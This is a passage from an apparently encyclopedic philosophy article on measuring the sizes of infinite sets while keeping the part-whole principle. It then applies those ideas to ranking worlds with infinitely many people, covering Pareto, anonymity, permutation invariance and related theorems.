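A better defence is to consider the whole family of numerosity assignments instead of choosing a single ultrafilter. Wenmackers suggests this approach, adapting a proposal from probability theory. One can then rely on the comparisons that all the assignments share. The squares are fewer than the even numbers on every assignment, while the even numbers are either as many as the odd numbers or one fewer, depending on the assignment.

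Trlifajová (2024), in *Sizes of Countable Sets*, arrives at such a theory by reconstructing Bolzano's, without any ultrafilter. She compares the rows of running totals directly, and one set is at most as large as another if its entries are no higher from some column onwards. This amounts to accepting only the comparisons on which all free ultrafilters agree, because a set of columns is large for every one of them exactly when it leaves out finitely many columns. Anyone can work out the rows, so the theory is constructive, but it orders the sets only partly. Wenmackers's set of alternating stretches is incomparable with the squares, the even numbers and the odd numbers. (Peano had the necessary idea in 1910, when he proposed that sequences which agree from some point on have the same "end" value, but he did not apply it to the sizes of sets.)

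The order of counting still matters. If squares and non-squares alternate, starting with a square, the running totals for the squares are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, ..., and at every point there are either as many squares as non-squares or one more. In the usual order, the non-squares eventually far outnumber the squares.

### The minimal proposal

Massas (2024) argues in *A New Way Out of Galileo's Paradox* that this dependence on order comes from an intuition about density, which people confuse with the part-whole principle. The principle is only that a set is larger than its proper parts, not that a set is smaller if its members are more spread out along the number line.

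His own definition does not use the number line. A set A is at most as large as a set B if A has only finitely many members outside B, and B has at least as many members outside A. This amounts to cancelling the members that the sets share and comparing what is left. The even numbers without 2 and the even numbers without 4 are equal in size, because cancelling leaves only 4 in the first set and only 2 in the second. Every square is a number, but infinitely many numbers are not squares, so the squares are fewer. The part-whole principle holds in general, because cancelling a proper part against its whole leaves nothing of the part and something of the whole.

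Two sets are incomparable if each has infinitely many members outside the other. This is true of the even and odd numbers, the squares and the even numbers, and the squares and the non-squares. The proposal therefore supports Salviati's opening step, that there are more numbers than squares, but not his remark that most numbers are not squares.

Massas bases his case for accepting so many gaps on what he calls the invariance problem. Under both numerosity and Trlifajová's theory, there are fewer powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, ...) than squares. One can swap the labels of the powers of two that are not squares with those of the squares that are not powers of two (2 with 9, 8 with 25, 32 with 36, and so on), leaving every other label unchanged. This exchanges the two sets, so it reverses the comparison.

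He thinks that applying the same relabelling to both sets should never change which is larger, a condition he calls relative invariance. One reason is practical, since comparing two infinite collections of stars would require numbering the stars first, and without relative invariance the answer could depend on the numbering. The other reason is that a set has no structure beyond its members. Relabelling never changes whether one set is part of another, so it would be odd if it changed which has more members.

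Numerosity compares sets using the numbers up to n, for larger and larger n. Massas's "generic approach", in the later part of the paper, allows any finite sample of numbers instead. A is at most as large as B if some finite sample never contains more members of A than of B, however one enlarges it. A sample containing just the number 2 is enough to show that there are fewer squares than numbers, since every larger sample also contains more numbers than squares. No sample settles the comparison between the squares and the powers of two, because one can always enlarge it until it contains more squares than powers of two, or the reverse.

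This definition gives exactly the same comparisons as the minimal proposal. Massas also proves that, under some modest conditions, no other relation satisfies both the part-whole principle and relative invariance. The conditions are that the relation is transitive, agrees with ordinary counting for finite sets, makes every set at least as large as its parts, and allows comparisons between separate parts to be combined. So no measure can have both properties and also compare every pair of sets. Cardinality violates the part-whole principle, numerosity violates relative invariance, and the minimal proposal does not compare every pair.

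The theorem answers Parker's complaint about arbitrariness, at least for comparisons between sets. Parker also wants the size of a single set to stay the same under a shift or relabelling, which no theory with the part-whole principle can guarantee. Massas shows that this stronger condition is equivalent to relative invariance plus the comparability of all sets, and he sees no reason to require that all sets be comparable. He denies that his theory is too weak, but his theorem supports Parker on this point, because it shows that a theory with the part-whole principle must either stop at comparisons that reduce to counting finite remainders or let the labels affect the result.

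The table compares the measures on four sets, where N is the set of all the numbers 1, 2, 3, ...:

| Measure | N | N without 1 | Even numbers | Squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardinality | ℵ₀ | ℵ₀ | ℵ₀ | ℵ₀ |
| Natural density | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Numerosity | α | α − 1 | whole part of α/2 | whole part of √α |
| Trlifajová's sizes | largest | one fewer than N | fewer than N without 1 | fewer than the even numbers |
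| Minimal proposal | largest | one fewer than N | fewer than N without 1 | fewer than N without 1; incomparable with the even numbers |

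## Comparing worlds with infinitely many people

Utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up how well everyone's life goes. Bostrom (2011) argues in *Infinite Ethics* that if the universe contains infinitely many people and the adding follows Cantor's arithmetic, nothing anyone does can change the total. A person can help or harm only finitely many others, and ℵ₀ stays the same when one adds or removes a finite number. Causing a famine would therefore leave the world with exactly as much happiness and misery as preventing one. Subtracting the misery from the happiness does not help, because ℵ₀ − ℵ₀ has no definite value. Taking an average does not help either, because a finite change does not alter the average over infinitely many people.

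Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. It arises even for someone who is unsure whether the universe is infinite, since any chance above zero that it is makes the expected totals infinite whatever one does. That chance is not negligible. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, cites satellite data on the curvature of the observable universe that are consistent with infinite space and infinitely many inhabitants.

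The problem also affects people who aren't utilitarians. In *Infinite aggregation*, Wilkinson (2020) imagines a choice between rescuing one stranger and rescuing five others, while infinitely many people elsewhere live good lives. The total good is the same either way, so anyone who would save the five because that does more good no longer has that reason to save them.

### Galileo's squares as people

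One world contains people numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on, and another contains only those with square numbers. Everyone in both worlds is equally happy. The two populations can be paired one to one, so their cardinal totals are equal. Yet the first world contains everyone in the second, just as happy, and infinitely many other happy people. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, find it implausible for a theory that adds up value to rank such worlds as equally good.

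Some philosophers doubt that adding happy people makes a world better, even when the numbers are finite. Keeping the population fixed avoids that dispute. Suppose everyone exists in both worlds, each with welfare level 1 (happy) or 0. In the world Squares, the happy people are those whose numbers are squares. In the world Fourths, they are those whose numbers are fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256, ...), which are the squares of the squares.

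| Person | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | ... | All non-squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... | 0 |
| Fourths | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ... | 0 |

Two principles conflict over this pair:

- Pareto: if two worlds have the same people, and one is better for someone and worse for no one, it is the better world.
- Anonymity: exchanging welfare levels among people, even infinitely many at once, leaves a world exactly as good.

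Pareto implies that Squares is better than Fourths, since person 4 and infinitely many others are happier in Squares and nobody is less happy. But anonymity implies that the worlds are equally good, since we can turn Squares into Fourths by reassigning the happiness levels among the same people. The nth fourth power gets the level of the nth square, and the nth of the remaining people gets the level of the nth non-square.

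The example needs fourth powers because no exchange turns Squares into a world where everyone is happy. An exchange only rearranges existing levels, so the infinitely many zeros in Squares must still go to someone. For an exchange to turn one world into another, both the happy people and the unhappy people must pair off between the two worlds. The unhappy people in Squares and Fourths can pair off because both worlds have infinitely many of them.

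### Pareto or anonymity

Hamkins and Montero gave up the Pareto principle in 2000. They imagined a soccer team with a player for every integer, in which player k has talent k. After a trainer raises everyone's talent by one, the team still has exactly one player at each level, so Hamkins and Montero concluded that the training had not improved the team. They kept a weaker rule, that one world is at least as good as another if it is at least as good for everyone.

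Lauwers and Vallentyne begin their reply by asking whether players or positions carry the value. If each player improves and then takes over the position of the next most talented, every position has the same talent as before, and they agree that the team is no better. So they suppose that everyone stays put, and argue as follows:

1. Take a team whose players all have talent 0 and raise one of them to 1. The total rises from 0 to 1, so the team improves.
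2. Now raise all the others to 1. By the weaker rule, the team is at least as good as it was a moment ago, so it is better than it was at the start.
3. Which of two teams is better depends only on the differences at each position. Adding the same amounts to both teams therefore changes nothing.
4. The soccer team after training differs from the team before by 1 at every position, just as in step 2. The training therefore improved it.

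Hamkins and Montero accept the principles behind steps 1 and 2, so they must reject step 3, and Lauwers and Vallentyne admit that one can do so consistently. Step 3 is natural for someone who adds up value, but it compares worlds position by position, and a defender of anonymity thinks that only the overall pattern matters. The case for Pareto looks stronger when the example is about people's lives instead of soccer talent, because if everyone gains, it is hard to see on whose behalf anyone could deny that things have improved.

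Much of Anonymity's appeal comes from impartiality, the idea that it should not matter who is happy. Wilkinson answers that impartiality requires indifference only between benefits to equal numbers of people, and the dispute is about whether two infinite worlds contain equal numbers of happy people. Someone who compares sizes by pairing will call Squares and Fourths equal, but someone who counts a set as larger than its proper parts can prefer Squares without favouring anybody.

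Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, keep full anonymity but weaken Pareto so that it requires ranking one world above another only when the first is worse for no generation and better for all but finitely many. They prove that a numerical measure of welfare can meet both conditions exactly when the possible welfare levels include no set ordered like the integers (..., −1, 0, 1, ...). The talents in infinite soccer are ordered this way.

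### Why some worlds are incomparable

Those who keep Pareto can still accept a weaker kind of impartiality called permutation invariance, which requires that the ranking of two worlds stay the same if one makes the same exchange of people in both. This is Massas's relative invariance applied to people. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, point out that a ranking based on Pareto alone gives nobody special treatment. Such a ranking violates anonymity but satisfies permutation invariance.

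Askell showed that no ranking can satisfy Pareto and permutation invariance and also compare every pair of worlds. Three worlds are enough for the proof:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | ... |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evens | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ... |
| Multiples of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ... |
| Odds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ... |

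1. By Pareto, Evens is better than Multiples of 4.
2. Exchanging 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on turns Evens into Odds and Odds into Evens. If Evens were better than Odds, permutation invariance would make Odds better than Evens as well, which is impossible. For the same reason, Odds cannot be better than Evens.
3. Suppose that they are equally good. Then Odds, like Evens, is better than Multiples of 4.
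4. Exchanging 1 with 4, 3 with 8, 5 with 12, and so on, while leaving 2, 6, 10, ... alone, turns Odds into Multiples of 4 and the reverse. Multiples of 4 would then be better than Odds, which contradicts step 3.

Evens and Odds are therefore incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. Apart from the two principles, the proof assumes only that "at least as good as" is transitive. Askell argues that most pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable, including pairs with partly or wholly different populations. She accepts this rather than give up Pareto.

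### The most that the two principles allow

A better-designed ranking might leave fewer gaps. Goodman and Lederman prove that, with two welfare levels, there is a limit to how many it can close. Their ranking subtracts each person's welfare in world v from the same person's welfare in world w and adds up the differences. World w is at least as good as v if

Σ (w(x) − v(x)) is zero, positive or +∞, with the same result in whatever order one adds the terms.

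This is the largest transitive ranking that satisfies Pareto and permutation invariance. If w is at least as good as v in another such ranking, it is in this one too.

A case with three people gives part of the reason. Suppose a ranking made a world in which only person 1 is happy at least as good as one in which only persons 2 and 3 are. If we exchange persons 1 and 2 in both worlds, permutation invariance implies that a world in which only 2 is happy is at least as good as one in which only 1 and 3 are. By Pareto, the world in which only 1 and 3 are happy is better than the world in which only 1 is. The world in which only 1 is happy is, by assumption, at least as good as the world in which only 2 and 3 are, and by Pareto this last world is better than the one in which only 2 is. The world in which only 2 is happy would therefore be better than itself, which is impossible.

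With only two welfare levels, the sum can be found by counting. Let p be the number of people who are happy only in w, and q the number who are happy only in v. Then p of the differences are 1, q are −1, and the rest are 0.

- If p and q are both finite, the sum is p − q in every order.
- If only p is infinite, the sum is +∞. If only q is infinite, it is −∞.
- If both are infinite, the result depends on the order. Taking two ones for each minus one sends the running total to +∞, and taking two minus ones for each one sends it to −∞. Neither world is then at least as good as the other.

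So w is at least as good as v exactly when q is finite and p is at least q. If we replace each world with the set of people who are happy in it, the best ranking of two-level worlds under these principles is the same as Massas's minimal proposal for ranking sets by size. That proposal cancels the members that two sets share and compares what is left. Squares is better than Fourths and incomparable with a world in which only the non-squares are happy.

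The bare Pareto ranking also satisfies both principles, but it cannot rank a world with ten happy people above a world in which one other person is happy. Massas's further conditions exclude rankings that make so few comparisons. Goodman and Lederman's theorem shows that no ranking satisfying both principles can compare two worlds that the sum leaves incomparable.

With more welfare levels, the two principles allow rankings that go beyond the sum. Suppose that the even-numbered people have level 2 in one world, the odd-numbered people have level 1 in another, and everyone else has 0. The sum does not rank these worlds, but Goodman and Lederman construct a ranking that satisfies both principles and puts the world with the 2s higher. To restore the theorem for worlds with finitely many different levels, they add an axiom about mixtures. If w is at least as good as v, this must remain true when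 both are mixed with any third world in the same proportions, by taking a weighted average of each person's welfare. An egalitarian could reasonably reject the axiom, because it rules out a concern for equality.

Even the extra axiom does not settle every comparison when one world can contain infinitely many levels. If the even-numbered people have 1 in one world, and the odd-numbered people have 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... in another, the gains and the losses both add up to infinity. A ranking that satisfies all three axioms can still place the world of the even-numbered people higher.

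Lauwers and Vallentyne had already derived the same ranking by sums in 2004, from principles that include the ones they used against Hamkins and Montero. Goodman and Lederman found and corrected an error in one of Lauwers and Vallentyne's theorems about the ranking. The ranking avoids Bostrom's paralysis in the rescue case because five people gain and one loses, so the sum is 4 however many others exist.

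### Adding up by place

Few choices affect only finitely many people. Wilkinson notes that helping someone across a road delays drivers, which changes when some of them conceive and therefore which children they have, and the effects continue without end. If the future is infinite, an ordinary act may leave infinitely many people better off and infinitely many worse off. The ranking by sums then usually cannot compare the outcomes.

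He makes the point more strongly with an endless line of people. Someone must let either every second person or every fifth person die. Persons 5, 15, 25, ... survive only in the first case, and infinitely many others survive only in the second, so Pareto for people and permutation invariance together imply that the outcomes are incomparable. Wilkinson finds this unacceptable, because in any long stretch of the line far more people die in the first case.

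His remedy is to add up value by its place in space and time. He compares the two worlds' total value within distance r of a starting point P, as r grows. One world is better if, for every choice of P, its total is higher at all distances beyond some point. In the endless line, letting every fifth person die leaves about three more survivors in every ten people than the alternative, so its total soon becomes higher and stays higher.

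A rule that compares worlds by how densely happiness fills them makes people's locations matter. Bostrom describes a hotel with infinitely many rooms, in which two of every three guests are happy. The guests can swap rooms so that only every third room has a happy guest, although every room is still full and nobody's welfare has changed. The rule implies that the swap made things worse. Bostrom thinks this conflicts with classical utilitarianism, which values people's welfare regardless of where they live.

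Pareto for places can even reverse Pareto for people. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, adapts an example in which one person comes into existence in each period and lives for two periods, a bad one and then a good one:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | ... | Whole life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | −2 | 4 | | | | 2 |
| Person 2 | | −8 | 16 | | | 8 |
| Person 3 | | | −32 | 64 | | 32 |
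| Person 4 | | | | −128 | ... | 128 |
| Total for the period | −2 | −4 | −16 | −64 | ... | |

In one example, every life is worth living, but every period contains more bad than good. This world is better for everybody, but worse at every time, than a world in which the same people have welfare 0 throughout. Jonsson regards the example as decisive against treating times as the bearers of value.

Wilkinson accepts some counterintuitive results of this kind in order to compare the outcomes people actually face. That is reasonable only if his rule does compare them, and the simple version above often does not. Suppose an act saves k lives and then changes the future in endless random ways, each as likely to add value as to remove it. The running difference starts at k and then moves up and down at random. With probability 1 it keeps returning to zero, however large k is, so neither outcome stays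 ahead. Wilkinson therefore replaces the simple rule with a stronger one designed to handle such cases.

Jonsson proposes to compare "people at times" instead. The person born at time t in one future is the counterpart of whoever is born at time t in another, even if they are different people. This helps when a choice changes who will exist. Suppose that using up a resource gives successive generations welfare levels of 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, ..., while conserving it gives 2, 2, 2, .... If the two futures contain different people, Pareto for people does not apply. Matching people by time of birth allows one to say that conservation is better, because only the first two generations do worse and all the rest do better. It also makes the world in the table better than the world of zeros, because each person's welfare is counted over their whole life.

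### Infinite totals

Bostrom also objects that all such rankings may establish which of two worlds is better, but not by how much, so nobody can use them to weigh a small chance of one world against a large chance of another. Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) measures these differences by extending numerosity from sets to endless streams of welfare. If ω is the total of 1, 1, 1, ... (the α of numerosity theory), then the total of 2, 2, 2, ... is 2ω. With the people in numerical order, Squares is worth about √ω and Fourths about the fourth root of ω, so Squares comes out infinitely better.

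A finite improvement always raises the total by its own amount, and a probability p of receiving ω is worth pω. Pareto holds, and rearranging finitely many terms doesn't change the total, though rearranging infinitely many can. Delaying the stream 1, 2, 3, ... by one period gives 0, 1, 2, 3, ..., which is worth ω less. Ord replies that anyone who accepts Pareto must accept this loss, because taking one unit from every period of the original stream gives the same stream.

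As with numerosity, some totals depend on the choice of free ultrafilter. The stream 1, −2, 3, −4, ... has running totals 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, .... The stream's value is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd-numbered places form a large set, and −ω/2 if the even-numbered places do, so the choice of ultrafilter determines whether the stream is infinitely good or infinitely bad. Ord prefers to assert only what is true on every ultrafilter, which again leaves many pairs unranked.

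The method also requires terms that come in order, as generations do. A population has no inherent order, and Ord does not see how to apply the method without one. He instead applies it to welfare spread through space, adding outwards from a chosen origin, but physicists generally hold that space has no privileged point to start from.
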